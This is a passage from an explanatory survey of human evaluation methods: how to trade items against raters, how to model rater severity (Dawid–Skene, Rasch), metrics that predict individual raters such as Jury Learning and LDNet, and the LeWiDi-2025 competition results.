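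### More items or more raters?

For the same money, a researcher can have 1,000 items rated once or 100 items rated ten times. In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved that one label per item is best for finding the more accurate of two binary classifiers (programs that sort items into two classes). They define an item's correct label as the one most of the rater population would choose, and assume that each rater picks it with probability q above one half.

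If one classifier is more accurate than another by ε, its expected lead on each test item is (2q − 1)ε, where q is the probability that a label is correct, because wrong labels cancel part of its advantage. With q = 0.7, the lead is 0.4ε. Taking the majority of five raters raises label accuracy to 84% and the lead to 0.67ε, about 1.7 times as much. But the same number of labels would cover five times as many items with one label each. The total lead relative to chance variation grows with the square root of the number of items, so this would increase it by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, which is more than the gain from majority voting.

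This is only the intuition. The full proof covers any odd number of labels when the budget is large enough. For smaller budgets, Dorner and Hardt checked nearly five billion combinations of settings by computer, and single labels were consistently best. The result can fail if the label errors favour the worse classifier or if finding new items is expensive.

A similar pattern appears in machine translation. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) compared studies with one rating per document to studies with two ratings per document on half as many documents. Single ratings consistently gave more stable rankings of the translation systems.

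Both results concern targets for which disagreement is noise. The answer changes when the target is the raters' distribution, as Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) found in *Forest vs Tree*. They simulated one model whose ratings follow the same distribution as the human raters' and another whose distribution mixes in 30% random noise. They then looked for the smallest total number of ratings with which a significance test could distinguish the two models. The results for three of their datasets are below, with ratings per item in brackets.

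| Dataset | Accuracy against the majority label | Manhattan distance between distributions |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of social media comments | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) |
| Offensiveness across 21 countries | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) |

*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) likewise found that collecting as many as 100 ratings per item can make a comparison more reproducible on a fixed budget. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary for practitioners, Korn and Welty (2026) advise adding items when testing against a majority vote and adding raters when the range of opinion matters. They say that the usual three to five raters per item are often too few, and that about 1,000 ratings in total can be enough if the split between items and raters suits the measure.

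The very high numbers of raters deserve some caution. At 80 ratings per item, 500 ratings cover only six items. That is enough in the simulation because the noisy model has the same proportion of noise on every item. A real metric might handle insults well and sarcasm badly, and six items could easily miss the difference. Pandita and colleagues did not explore other kinds of noise or check their results by collecting new ratings. Their confidence intervals also suggest using fewer raters, since with the same total budgets the interval for the Manhattan distance was narrowest at five to seven ratings per item.

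These simulations also treat every rating as independent, although most people rate many items. In the toxicity dataset, the same raters judged all 20 comments in a batch. If one of them tends to call everything toxic, that tendency affects all 20 ratings, and the errors don't cancel out as independent ones would. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, repeated the comparison by resampling real ratings instead of generating them from a formula. Telling the two models apart by accuracy took 500 ratings when they drew raters separately for each comment, but 2,500 when they kept the batches together. With the square root of Jensen–Shannon divergence, the number rose from 500 to 1,000. Researchers can only account for this dependence if the dataset records who gave each rating, and many datasets don't.

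## How are strict, lenient and careless raters modelled?

If a dataset records who gave each rating, researchers can estimate how strict each rater is and correct for it. The simplest model is additive:

rating = item quality − rater severity + noise

Severity is a constant that a rater subtracts from every score, and it is negative for a lenient rater. Noise covers everything else, including carelessness and disagreement about particular items.

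Suppose a strict rater scores system A's translations out of 100, and a lenient rater scores system B's. Both raters also score the same twenty translations from other sources. Their average scores are as follows.

| | Strict rater | Lenient rater |
|---|---|---|
| System A's translations | 62 | not rated |
| System B's translations | not rated | 70 |
| Twenty shared translations | 55 | 70 |

B leads by 8 points on the raw scores. But the lenient rater scored identical translations 15 points higher than the strict rater did, so the model estimates their severities as +7.5 and −7.5. Removing these gives A a score of 69.5 and B a score of 62.5, which puts A ahead.

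The correction depends on the shared translations. Without them, raising the strict rater's severity and system A's quality by the same amount would not change the ratings the model predicts. More shared translations make the correction more precise. If the noise in each rating has a standard deviation of 10 points, the estimated gap between the raters has a standard error of about 3 points with twenty shared translations and about 6 with five.

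Severity differs considerably even among professionals. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had six professional translators per language pair mark errors in translations. Most major errors cost 5 points and most minor ones 1, so higher scores are worse. Each translator did about the same amount of work, with the same number of segments from each system, so their averages should have been similar. The averages were within about 20% of the mean for English–German, where the strictest translator was 23% above it, and within about 30% for Chinese–English.

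These gaps are large compared with the differences between systems. In Chinese–English, the strictest translator averaged 6.27 points per segment and the most lenient 3.50, while the eight machine translation systems ranged only from 5.03 to 5.85. The worst system would have scored about 4.2 and come first if the most lenient translator alone had judged it.

### Standardising each rater's scores

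A common correction is to standardise each rater's scores by subtracting the rater's mean and dividing by the rater's standard deviation. A score of 65 becomes +1 if the rater has a mean of 55 and a standard deviation of 10, but −1 if the rater has a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 5. Dividing by the standard deviation also corrects for differences in how widely raters spread their scores.

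WMT, an annual machine translation competition, has used this method with direct assessment, in which raters score translations from 0 to 100. Standardisation can change the ranking when systems have similar scores. In the 2020 Chinese–English results that Freitag and colleagues reproduce, the raw averages of DeepMind's system and VolcTrans were half a point apart. DeepMind's system had the highest raw average but came sixth after standardisation, while VolcTrans rose from fifth to first.

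Standardisation assumes that raters saw comparable items. If the two raters in the worked example had each judged a different system, both systems would average exactly zero after standardisation, and any real difference between them would be lost. The error is smaller when a rater happens to get better translations, but subtracting that rater's high mean still makes those translations' scores too low. WMT was exposed to this problem because, as Freitag and colleagues note, the rated documents differed between systems.

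### Giving competing translations to the same raters

A safer remedy is to have the same rater judge every system's translation of a document. In the additive model, the difference between the rater's scores for translations A and B is (quality of A − severity) − (quality of B − severity), plus noise. The severity terms cancel, so there is no need to estimate them.

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* compared ways of assigning translations to raters by simulating many small studies from a large set of translation ratings. A design counted as stable if a repeat study kept the order of every pair of systems that the original study had found to be significantly different. For English–German, giving all translations of a document to the same rater roughly doubled stability compared with unrestricted assignment. Giving each rater equal numbers of translations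 from every system, but from different documents, also helped, though generally less. This balances a rater's overall severity but not, for instance, their strong stylistic preferences about one kind of text.

Standardising the scores as well brought only modest further gains in most cases. It helped much more in studies with unrestricted assignment or very uneven workloads, so it is mainly useful for compensating for a weak study design after the ratings have been collected.

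In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) combined both methods by having the same three translators judge every system's version of a document and then standardising the scores. They also excluded all segments rated by one outlier, which cut their Chinese–English data from 377 segments to 220. This rater had marked significantly more errors than the others but, like them, became more consistent when two translations appeared side by side. That looks more like strictness than carelessness, so a severity correction might have saved some of the data.

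Same-rater assignment works for comparing systems, but it doesn't remove rater severity from the individual scores. A metric trained on those scores would still learn from a mixture of quality and severity.

### Dawid–Skene: estimating labels and reliability together

Subtracting a rater's severity doesn't work when ratings are categories such as pass and fail. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a model, developed for categories in patient records, that estimates how often each observer makes each kind of error, even when nobody knows the true answers.

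Each rater has a confusion matrix, a table of the probability that the rater chooses each label given each true label. Passonneau and Carpenter's *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* gives an example with three raters and two labels, which we can call bad and good. In the example, 20% of items are bad.

| Rater | Chance of choosing "bad" for a bad item | Chance of choosing "bad" for a good item | Label given to this item |
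|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.40 | bad |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.30 | bad |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.20 | good |

To estimate the item's true label, the model multiplies the share of bad items by the chance that a bad item would get these three labels, which gives 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975. The same calculation for a good item gives 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768. The probability that the item is bad is therefore 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or 0.11, although two of the three raters called it bad. The probability is this low partly because bad items are rare. If half of all items were bad, it would be 0.34, and the model would still favour "good" against the majority.

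In practice, nobody knows the confusion matrices in advance. The algorithm starts from a rough guess at the true labels, such as the share of votes for each one, and then alternates between two steps:

1. Estimate the share of bad items and each rater's confusion matrix, treating the current label probabilities as fractions of items. The item above counts as 0.11 of a bad item and 0.89 of a good one, so rater 1's verdict adds 0.11 to that rater's correct "bad" labels and 0.89 to their false alarms.
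2. Recalculate every item's label probabilities from the new matrices, as in the example.

The algorithm repeats both steps until the numbers settle. Raters who often match the emerging consensus gain influence, which in turn changes the consensus.

The matrices distinguish careless raters from strict ones. A careless rater who chooses "bad" 90% of the time has no effect on the result, because that label is equally likely for good and bad items. A strict rater might choose "bad" for 95% of bad items and 50% of good ones. A "bad" from this rater is weak evidence, since it is only 1.9 times as likely for a bad item as for a good one, but a "good" is strong evidence because it is ten times as likely for a good item as for a bad one. Excluding the rater for disagreeing with others would lose that information.

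The model assumes that raters make their errors independently once the true label is fixed, which *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) describes as its key assumption. This assumption can fail on hard items, where the same misleading sentence may cause many raters to make the same error. The GLAD model, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) presents as an extension of Dawid–Skene, sets the chance of a correct label at 1 / (1 + e^(−ab)), where a is the rater's ability and b is how easy the item is. A rater with a = 2 is right 88% of the time when b = 1, but only 55% when b = 0.1. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) also adds effects for how well an item separates good raters from poor ones and how easily raters can guess its label.

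Dawid–Skene also treats the points of a rating scale as unordered categories, as *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) points out, so when the correct rating is 5, a 4 counts as no closer than a 1. On a five-point scale, the model has to estimate 5 × 4 = 20 separate probabilities for each rater, which is too many to estimate well for someone who has rated thirty items.

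### Rasch models for rating scales

Many-facet Rasch models, which come from educational testing, keep the order of the scale and need only one severity value per rater. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits one to ratings of summaries from 1 to 5. For each pair of neighbouring ratings c and c + 1, the model is

log [P(c + 1) / P(c)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ_c

where P is the probability of a rating, θ is the summary's quality, ρ is the rater's severity, δ is how hard it is to score well on the aspect being rated, and τ_c is the difficulty of the step from c to c + 1.

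Suppose an average rater is equally likely to give a summary a 3 or a 4. For a rater whose severity is one unit higher, the odds of a 4 against a 3 fall from 1 to e⁻¹, or about 0.37. If this rater gives the summary either a 3 or a 4, the probability that it is a 4 is 27%. A Rasch model also assigns probabilities only to ratings on the scale, whereas the additive model might predict an impossible score of 0.5 for a poor summary and a strict rater.

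Researchers can place LLM raters on the same severity scale as people. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) used a dataset in which 11,143 people had answered ten questions about the hatefulness of social media comments. They fixed each comment's score and each question's difficulty at the values estimated from these people, then estimated the severity of nine LLMs. All nine were less severe than the median person, which in this study means they were more willing to call a comment hateful.

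But a single severity value did not capture important differences. Relative to their overall severity, the LLMs were especially likely to apply the general label "hate speech" and generally less likely to find dehumanisation or calls for violence. Their severity also depended on whom a comment targeted, and all nine flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their overall severity would predict. Reversing the order of the ten questions made most of the models more severe on the same comments.

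Rasch models can also reveal problems that agreement coefficients miss. Each step up the scale should require a more hateful comment than the step before. For the LLMs' answers about violence, the estimated steps were out of order, even though the LLMs agreed with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.76).

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) warns that human raters' severity can also drift over time and needs monitoring. A project that estimates severity only once, from a test at the start, may therefore apply the wrong correction to later ratings.

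### From rater models to metrics

The simplest way to use these models in a metric is to train the metric on the corrected quality estimates instead of the raw averages. *Modelling Annotator Bias with Multi-task Gaussian Processes* (Cohn and Specia, 2013) instead models individual raters within the metric itself. Cohn and Specia argued that multiplying all of a rater's scores by a factor can't capture the differences between raters, because one may prefer grammatical translations and another better word choices.

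A Gaussian process predicts a translation's score from the scores of similar translations, giving the most weight to the closest matches. Cohn and Specia measured similarity with 17 simple features, such as sentence length. They multiplied this similarity by 1 + a if the same judge had scored both translations and left it unchanged otherwise. The model pools all judges when a is zero, and relies mostly on each judge's own ratings when a is large. Fitting a to the training data estimates how much the judges have in common.

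They tested this on English–Spanish translations. In one dataset, three professional translators rated the effort needed to correct each translation from 1 to 5. In the other, eight people corrected translations, and the methods predicted the logarithm of their editing time per word. The table shows the average absolute error of each method.

| Method | Effort ratings | Editing time |
|---|---|---|
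| Always predict the training average | 0.854 | 0.560 |
| Pool all judges | 0.725 | 0.583 |
| Model each judge separately | 0.706 | 0.509 |
| Combined model | 0.697 | 0.482 |

Knowing who the judge was made little difference to predictions of effort ratings but greatly improved predictions of editing times, which depend partly on the editor's typing speed and experience. Predicting each editor's average time, without using the translation, gave an error of 0.518, compared with 0.583 for the pooled model. This adjustment accounts for about half of the combined model's improvement over predicting the overall average.

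Modelling individual judges also helped to predict their average score. For the effort ratings, the average of the combined model's three predictions had an error of 0.659 against the judges' weighted average, compared with 0.668 for the best model trained directly on that average. Later neural metrics apply the same idea to individual listeners of synthetic speech.

With an LLM judge, a designer can leave the judge alone and correct its output. van den Burg, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments*, learn a linear mapping from the judge's ratings to those of an individual evaluator or a group. They write each rating as a row of zeros with a single 1 marking the chosen category. If Z holds the judge's rows and Y the evaluator's, the mapping is

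W = (ZᵀZ + λI)⁻¹ZᵀY

where λ is a very small number that keeps the calculation stable. For a new item, the method looks up the row of W for the judge's rating and picks the category with the highest value.

Because every row of Z has a single 1, each row of W contains, almost exactly, the shares of the evaluator's ratings on items to which the judge gave a particular rating. The method therefore replaces each of the judge's ratings with the rating the evaluator most often gave to the same items. For example, if the judge gave twenty items a 4, and the evaluator gave two of them a 2, twelve a 3 and six a 4, the row for 4 has about 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 in those positions, and the method turns every future 4 from the judge into a 3.

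The researchers report that agreement rose by an average of 142% across 29 tasks and three LLMs, using about 100 rated examples for most tasks. Most of this increase comes from a few tasks where agreement started close to zero. In one, a nurse had labelled many queries "not medical" where the LLMs chose "non-serious", and relabelling them raised agreement from 5.6% to 79.9% for Claude 3 Sonnet. This task and one on the fluency of summaries account for almost nine-tenths of that model's average gain of 117%. Its median gain across the tasks is about 7%.

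High agreement after the mapping can also be uninformative. On summary fluency, three different LLMs all reached about 80% agreement. This would happen if the evaluators gave nearly every summary the same rating and the mapping learned to output it each time. The mapping also can't learn an evaluator's taste, because its only input is the judge's rating. If the judge gives a witty answer and a dull one the same score, the mapped scores will be the same too, even for an evaluator who loves wit.

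### When a minority isn't mistaken

Severity models and Dawid–Skene assume that disagreement between raters is noise, so they treat even a minority's real difference of opinion as bias or error.

If ten people label comments as toxic or harmless, and three of them belong to a group that many of the comments insult, Dawid–Skene will tend to favour the labels of the other seven where the groups differ. For example, it might estimate that each of the seven labels 80% of toxic comments and 10% of harmless ones as toxic, while for each of the three the rates are 90% and 60%. A "toxic" label from one of the seven then multiplies the odds that a comment is toxic by 8, and one from the three by only 1.5. Even if all three label a comment toxic, their labels together multiply the odds by about 3.4, less than a single label from the majority, because the model treats their shared view as a high rate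 of false alarms.

An additive correction fails differently, because it shifts all of a rater's scores by the same amount. Suppose a rater scores a quarter of the chatbot answers 2 points lower than other raters do because those answers contain a stereotype, and agrees with the others on the rest. The rater's average is 0.5 points lower than the others', so the model adds 0.5 to every score. The rater's scores for the answers with stereotypes are still 1.5 points too low, and the scores for the remaining answers are now 0.5 points too high.

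*Modeling Multi-Rates Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* drops the assumption of a single truth for everyone. It groups raters who label texts in similar ways and estimates, for each group, a separate scale of how racist the texts are. This preserves a minority's view if enough of its members rated enough of the texts. But a group of raters who all misread the instructions would also get its own scale, because the labels alone aren't enough to tell whether people share a perspective or a mistake. Telling them apart takes other evidence, such as the written explanations that Weber-Genzel and colleagues collected.

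## Can a metric predict what a particular rater would say?

A metric can predict a particular rater's judgments to a useful degree if it already has some of that person's ratings. Using the rater's identity has cut prediction error by about a third on toxic comments, but on irony the best system barely beats always guessing the most common answer.

Unlike a severity correction, an individual-rater model can learn that someone is harsh on robotic voices but doesn't mind background noise.

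### Listeners of synthetic speech

Developers of synthetic voices usually have several listeners rate each clip from 1 to 5 and average the ratings into a mean opinion score. A metric can learn to predict this average directly, but then it gets only one training example per clip. *LDNet* (Huang, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) instead trains on every listener's rating, which provides more examples and lets the model account for differences between listeners.

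They built on an earlier model called MBNet, which has two parts. A mean network f predicts a clip's average rating, and a bias network g predicts how far a particular listener will depart from that average. For a clip x with an average rating of s̄, to which listener ℓ gave the rating s, the loss is

α(f(x) − s̄)² + λ(f(x) + g(x, ℓ) − s)²

The loss weights its two terms by α and λ, which Huang and colleagues set to 1 and 4. If a clip averages 3.4 and one listener gave it a 2, the loss is zero when f outputs 3.4 and g outputs −1.4. To score a new clip, MBNet drops the bias network and outputs f(x).

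Huang and colleagues considered this design inefficient, because both networks must learn to analyse speech and one of them then goes unused. Their model, LDNet, has a shared encoder E that turns the clip x into a list of numbers without using the listener's identity ℓ. A decoder D then predicts the listener's rating s from these numbers and ℓ. The loss is (D(E(x), ℓ) − s)².

LDNet has no separate output for the average rating, so Huang and colleagues tried two ways of getting one. One was to predict the rating of every listener in the training data and average the predictions. The other was to add an invented "mean listener" who gives each training clip its average rating. If four people rated a clip 2, 3, 3 and 4, the training data gets a fifth rating of 3 from the mean listener. For a new clip, the model then only has to predict the mean listener's rating.

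They tested these methods on BVCC, a dataset of 7,106 clips, each with eight ratings from a pool of 304 listeners. The table shows the squared error of the predicted averages and the rank correlation for the speech systems, where 1 means the predictions ranked the systems perfectly.

| Model and method | Error per clip | Error per system | Rank correlation of systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBNet, mean network only | 0.669 | 0.522 | 0.860 |
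| MBNet, average of all listeners | 0.492 | 0.271 | 0.860 |
| LDNet, average of all listeners | 0.333 | 0.173 | 0.870 |
| LDNet trained with a mean listener, average of all listeners | 0.316 | 0.157 | 0.881 |
| LDNet trained with a mean listener, mean listener only | 0.333 | 0.169 | 0.886 |

Averaging over all listeners greatly reduced MBNet's error but didn't change how well it ranked the systems. This suggests that the mean network's error came more from scores that were too high or too low overall than from scores in the wrong order. LDNet's better ranking isn't due only to how it treats listeners. When Huang and colleagues gave LDNet an encoder like MBNet's, its rank correlation was 0.855, slightly below MBNet's.

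Predicting the mean listener's ratings ranked the systems slightly better than averaging predictions for all 288 listeners in the training data, and it needs only one prediction per clip. On an older dataset with only four ratings per clip, training with a mean listener helped little, probably because an average of four ratings is less reliable than an average of eight.

*UTMOS* (Saeki, Xin and colleagues, 2022), an entry to a competition on predicting mean opinion scores, used the same shortcut. Its main model adds a listener's identity to features from a network already trained on large amounts of unlabelled speech. On BVCC, a version trained without listener identities had a higher error per clip (0.307, up from 0.276) but ranked systems slightly better (0.933, up from 0.925).

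Listener identities helped much more on a set of Chinese clips, for which the competition supplied only 136 rated training clips. Without the identities, the error per clip rose from 0.378 to 0.636 and the rank correlation of systems fell from 0.972 to 0.944. Saeki and colleagues had added ratings from their own listening test, so the model had to combine scores from different groups of people, and it makes sense that knowing who gave each score helped. The version without identities also used different loss function settings, so the identities may not account for the whole difference.

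### Men's and women's ratings of the same voices

A metric can also predict the average rating of a group of listeners. Ren, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *MOS-Bias* that men gave an average rating of 2.99 in BVCC's training data and women 2.89. The gap was 0.17 points for clips with average ratings between 1 and 2, but only 0.03 for those between 4 and 5. Subtracting a constant from men's ratings would therefore correct the worst clips too little and the best ones too much.

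Ren and colleagues also found that a standard metric, trained only on overall averages, came closer to men's ratings than to women's. Its squared error per clip was 0.372 against the men's average and 0.430 against the women's, even though more women than men had rated the typical clip. They conclude that the overall average reflects a male standard of quality. But a metric that consistently scored clips slightly too high would also come closer to the men's ratings, because men gave higher ratings than women.

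Their alternative has one output that predicts the overall average and another that predicts the men's or the women's average, depending on whether its input is 1 or 0. Training minimises the sum of the three squared errors.

| Output | Error against men's average | Error against women's average |
|---|---|---|
| Standard metric | 0.372 | 0.430 |
| New model, overall average | 0.335 | 0.366 |
| New model, output for that gender | 0.332 | 0.366 |

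The new model predicts both men's and women's ratings better, but its gender-specific outputs are hardly more accurate than its overall average. Nearly all of the improvement came from training on separate averages for men and women rather than from using the gender-specific outputs.

All of these speech experiments compare predictions with averages, so they don't show whether a metric knows what any one listener would say.

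### Simulated juries

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) tested predictions for individual people. It used 107,620 social media comments, each of which five people had rated from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). Most of the 17,280 raters judged only 20 comments. The dataset includes traits such as the raters' gender, race and political affiliation. When the researchers reduced the ratings to toxic or not toxic, two raters of the same comment disagreed 36% of the time.

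The model resembles the recommender systems that predict which films a viewer will like. It represents the comment, the rater and the rater's groups by three embeddings, which are lists of numbers that the model adjusts during training:

- The comment's embedding comes from a language model trained on tweets, so the model can handle comments that nobody has rated.
- The group embeddings combine evidence from everyone who shares a trait, which helps when a person has given few ratings.
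- The rater's embedding captures how that person differs from others in the same groups.

A network then multiplies and combines these numbers to predict the rating. Multiplying them lets the network learn, for instance, that a particular rater reacts strongly to insults about religion but not to swearing.

Gordon and colleagues tested the model on 5,000 new comments. A standard classifier, which gives each comment one score for everybody, missed individual ratings by an average of 0.90 points. Adding the raters' groups reduced this to 0.81, and adding their identities as well reduced it to 0.61. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore came from identifying the individual rater. The standard classifier was also much less accurate for some groups than for others, with an error of 1.12 for Black raters and 0.83 for Asian raters. The full model reduced these errors to 0.65 and 0.62.

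To get a single verdict, the person deploying the metric specifies a jury, usually of twelve, by listing the traits each juror should have. The system draws matching raters from the dataset, predicts each one's rating and averages the predictions. It repeats this with 100 different juries fitting the same description and reports the median of their averages. Suppose only five juries were drawn, with averages of 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.9, and that a score of 1 or more counts as toxic. The median is 1.1, so the verdict is "toxic", and the system can also report that two of the five juries would have decided otherwise. Taking the median limits the effect of an odd jury or a few badly predicted jurors, but it can't correct an error that affects most of them.

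Few comments in the dataset had enough ratings to check a jury's verdict, but 550 had ten. Gordon and colleagues treated each comment's ten raters as the jury and compared their average rating with the average of the model's predictions for the same people. The error was 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the standard classifier. The model had an advantage because its input identified the ten raters. With so few raters, a comment's average depends a lot on who judged it, and the standard classifier cannot account for that.

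### Who should choose the jury?

Gordon and colleagues argue that every toxicity classifier already has an implicit jury, the people who labelled its training data. In their dataset, that jury was 74% White. They think that the person who builds or deploys the classifier should choose openly whose views it follows, and that the organisation remains responsible for the result.

They asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries for a hypothetical platform, and could analyse the choices of 16. The share of non-White members in these juries was 2.9 times that in the dataset's implicit jury, and the share of non-binary members was 31.5 times as large. Most moderators said they wanted diversity or equal representation, and many gave more seats to groups that the sample comments attacked.

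The moderators' juries reversed an average of 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions, mostly on more divisive comments. Some of these reversals may not be due to who sat on the jury, because the jury model also predicts ratings more accurately and might have made them even with a jury that matched the original pool. No one assembled real juries of these kinds to check the verdicts.

A designer can also make the jury's composition depend on the comment. In one of the researchers' examples, women get six of the twelve seats when a comment mentions #MeToo, and Black jurors get six when it mentions #BLM. This gives more weight to people who may understand the harm better, but somebody still has to decide which groups a comment concerns.

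The system can also search for the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a verdict. Suppose eight jurors come from a group with an average predicted rating of 0.7, and four from a group with an average of 1.5. The jury's average is (8 × 0.7 + 4 × 1.5) / 12 = 0.97, just below the threshold for toxicity. Moving one seat from the larger group to the smaller one raises the average to 1.03 and reverses the verdict. This shows a moderator that the case is close, but a platform could use the same search to find a jury that gives the answer it wants.

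Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that someone could leave out a relevant group or deliberately choose racist jurors. They recommend publishing the jury's composition and letting the people affected try out alternative juries and challenge the choice. These safeguards seem necessary, because a more accurate model of each juror only makes the system better at carrying out whatever choice its owner makes. The simulated jurors also never discuss a case, so they can't change one another's minds as real jurors might.

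### Separate outputs or past ratings in the prompt

Jury learning represents each rater by an embedding. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2022) instead proposed giving each rater a separate output. All the outputs share one text encoder, which learns to represent text from every rater's labels, but each output learns only from its own rater's labels.

Giving each rater a separate output layer works best with a small pool and many ratings per person. If the encoder describes a text with 768 numbers, a common size, and raters choose between six ratings, a simple output layer has 768 × 6 + 6 = 4,614 parameters for each rater. With four raters and hundreds of ratings from each, that may be manageable. The sarcasm dataset in the LeWiDi-2025 competition has 872 raters with about 29 training ratings each, so the output layers alone would have about four million parameters. Each new rater would also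 need a new output layer to be trained before the model could predict their ratings.

An LLM can instead read some of the rater's past ratings in its prompt and continue the pattern, which is called in-context learning. The prompt might contain ten pairs of questions with the scores a person gave them, followed by an eleventh pair without a score. Nothing in the model is specific to that person, so the same model can predict the ratings of anyone whose past ratings fit in the prompt. But it has to process a long prompt for every prediction. *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (Sorensen and Choi, 2025) reports that predicting about 18,700 irony ratings took almost a day on one powerful processor.

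### The LeWiDi-2025 competition

Leonardelli and colleagues organised LeWiDi-2025, a competition on learning from disagreement. It is a good test of these designs because it scored them on the same data. Fifteen teams submitted predictions for one or more of its four datasets.

| Dataset | What raters judged | Items | Raters | Average training ratings per rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | How sarcastic a reply is, from 1 to 6 | 7,036 | 872 | 29 |
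| Irony | Whether a social media reply is ironic, in nine languages | 18,778 | 506 | 120 |
| Paraphrase | How closely two questions match, from −5 to 5 | 500 | 4 | 400 |
| NLI | Which of three labels apply to a pair of sentences | 500 | 4 | 361 |

The four best teams overall were the same in both tasks, predicting each rater's judgement and predicting the rating distribution:

- **Opt-ICL**, by Sorensen and Choi, uses a language model with 12 billion parameters. They first trained it on more than 40 other datasets that contain human variation or uncertainty, then on the competition's data. Its prompt includes the rater's demographics and as many past ratings as fit, about 16 to 35 on average.
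- **DeMeVa**, by Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), gives GPT-4o ten of the rater's past ratings, with no extra training and no demographics.
- **twinhter**, by Nguyen and Dang (2025), trains a much smaller language model on pairs of text and rater, and adds the rater's demographics.
- **McMaster** trains another small model, RoBERTa, with the raters' demographics.

The table shows their errors on individual judgements. For sarcasm and paraphrase, the error is the average distance from the true rating, as a share of the scale's range. For irony and NLI, it is the share of wrong labels, and each NLI label counts as a separate yes-or-no decision. The baseline always gives the most frequent label.

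| System | Sarcasm | Irony | Paraphrase | NLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-ICL | 0.156 | 0.289 | 0.119 | 0.270 |
| DeMeVa | 0.172 | 0.300 | 0.134 | 0.228 |
| twinhter | 0.228 | 0.319 | 0.080 | 0.124 |
| McMaster | 0.213 | 0.311 | 0.199 | 0.343 |
| Most frequent label | 0.239 | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.345 |
| Random label | 0.352 | 0.499 | 0.367 | 0.497 |

On sarcasm, Opt-ICL missed a person's rating by about 0.8 points on average, compared with 1.2 for the baseline. On irony, it was right about 71% of the time and the baseline 68%. It was the only system that did significantly better than the baseline on that dataset, and several did worse. Irony has far more test items than the other datasets, so this weak result isn't due to chance. The paraphrase and NLI scores come from only 50 test items each.

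The next table gives the errors in the predicted rating distributions, measured by Wasserstein distance for sarcasm and paraphrase and by Manhattan distance for irony and NLI. The baseline always predicts the average distribution in the training data.

| System | Sarcasm | Irony | Paraphrase | NLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-ICL | 0.746 | 0.422 | 1.200 | 0.449 |
| DeMeVa | 0.792 | 0.469 | 1.120 | 0.382 |
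| twinhter | 0.835 | 0.447 | 0.983 | 0.233 |
| McMaster | 0.803 | 0.439 | 1.605 | 0.638 |
| Average distribution | 1.170 | 0.518 | 3.231 | 0.595 |
| Random distribution | 1.543 | 0.687 | 3.350 | 0.676 |

According to Leonardelli and colleagues, the three leading teams all built their distributions from predictions for individual raters. Opt-ICL estimates the probability that each rater will choose each label. If it gives three raters probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 of calling a reply ironic, it can average these to predict that 50% will do so. DeMeVa predicts one label per rater and counts the labels, so the same probabilities would become one "ironic" and two "not ironic", or 33%. Counting labels discards the model's uncertainty about each rater. However, averaging probabilities was not always better. For sarcasm and NLI, Sorensen and Choi got their best results on practice data by combining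 the two methods.

To predict a single rating on a scale, Opt-ICL used the median of its predicted distribution, because the competition scored these predictions by absolute error. For yes-or-no questions, it used the more probable answer.

A model can also predict the distribution well without predicting individual raters. The PromotionGo team trained directly on the distributions, with no information about raters, and tied with Opt-ICL on irony at a distance of 0.428. On NLI, a team that measured how much an LLM's explanations for different labels conflicted tied for first place with twinhter, at 0.308. Even twinhter's sarcasm score matches that of its model without rater information, which did better than the version with it (0.835 against 0.86).

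Systems that model individual raters also had information that a metric scoring new outputs would lack. Opt-ICL averaged its predictions for the particular people who had judged each test item. Nobody has judged a new output yet, so a metric would have to average over the whole pool of raters or a chosen jury.

Explanations may have helped twinhter even more. In the paraphrase and NLI datasets, raters wrote a short reason for each judgement, and Nguyen and Dang added the rater's own reason to the model's input. They mention no exception for test items. If the test inputs also contained these reasons, the task was much easier than predicting a judgement in advance. For example, a rater who scored two questions at −1 explained, "The companies are different," which reveals the difference that caught the rater's attention. Opt-ICL and DeMeVa used explanations only from the rater's earlier judgements,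 so twinhter's lead on these two datasets is weak evidence that its method is better.

DeMeVa shows that an LLM can pick up a rater's scoring habit from a few examples. One of the paraphrase raters gave a 0 to many unrelated pairs that others scored below zero. GPT-4o reproduced this habit when predicting that rater's scores, and it never predicted a 0 for two others who rarely gave one. But the LLMs that Ignatev and colleagues tested often predicted that everyone would agree on items that seemed straightforward. In one such item, a person recalled when half an anna, an old Indian coin, could last a day, and somebody replied, "How old are you?" More than half of the raters found the reply ironic, which is hard to predict from a person's answers about other posts.

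### Past ratings and demographics

Sorensen and Choi measured what each part of the prompt contributed by removing it. The table shows the resulting errors on individual judgements.

| Version of Opt-ICL | Sarcasm | Irony | Paraphrase | NLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 0.156 | 0.289 | 0.119 | 0.270 |
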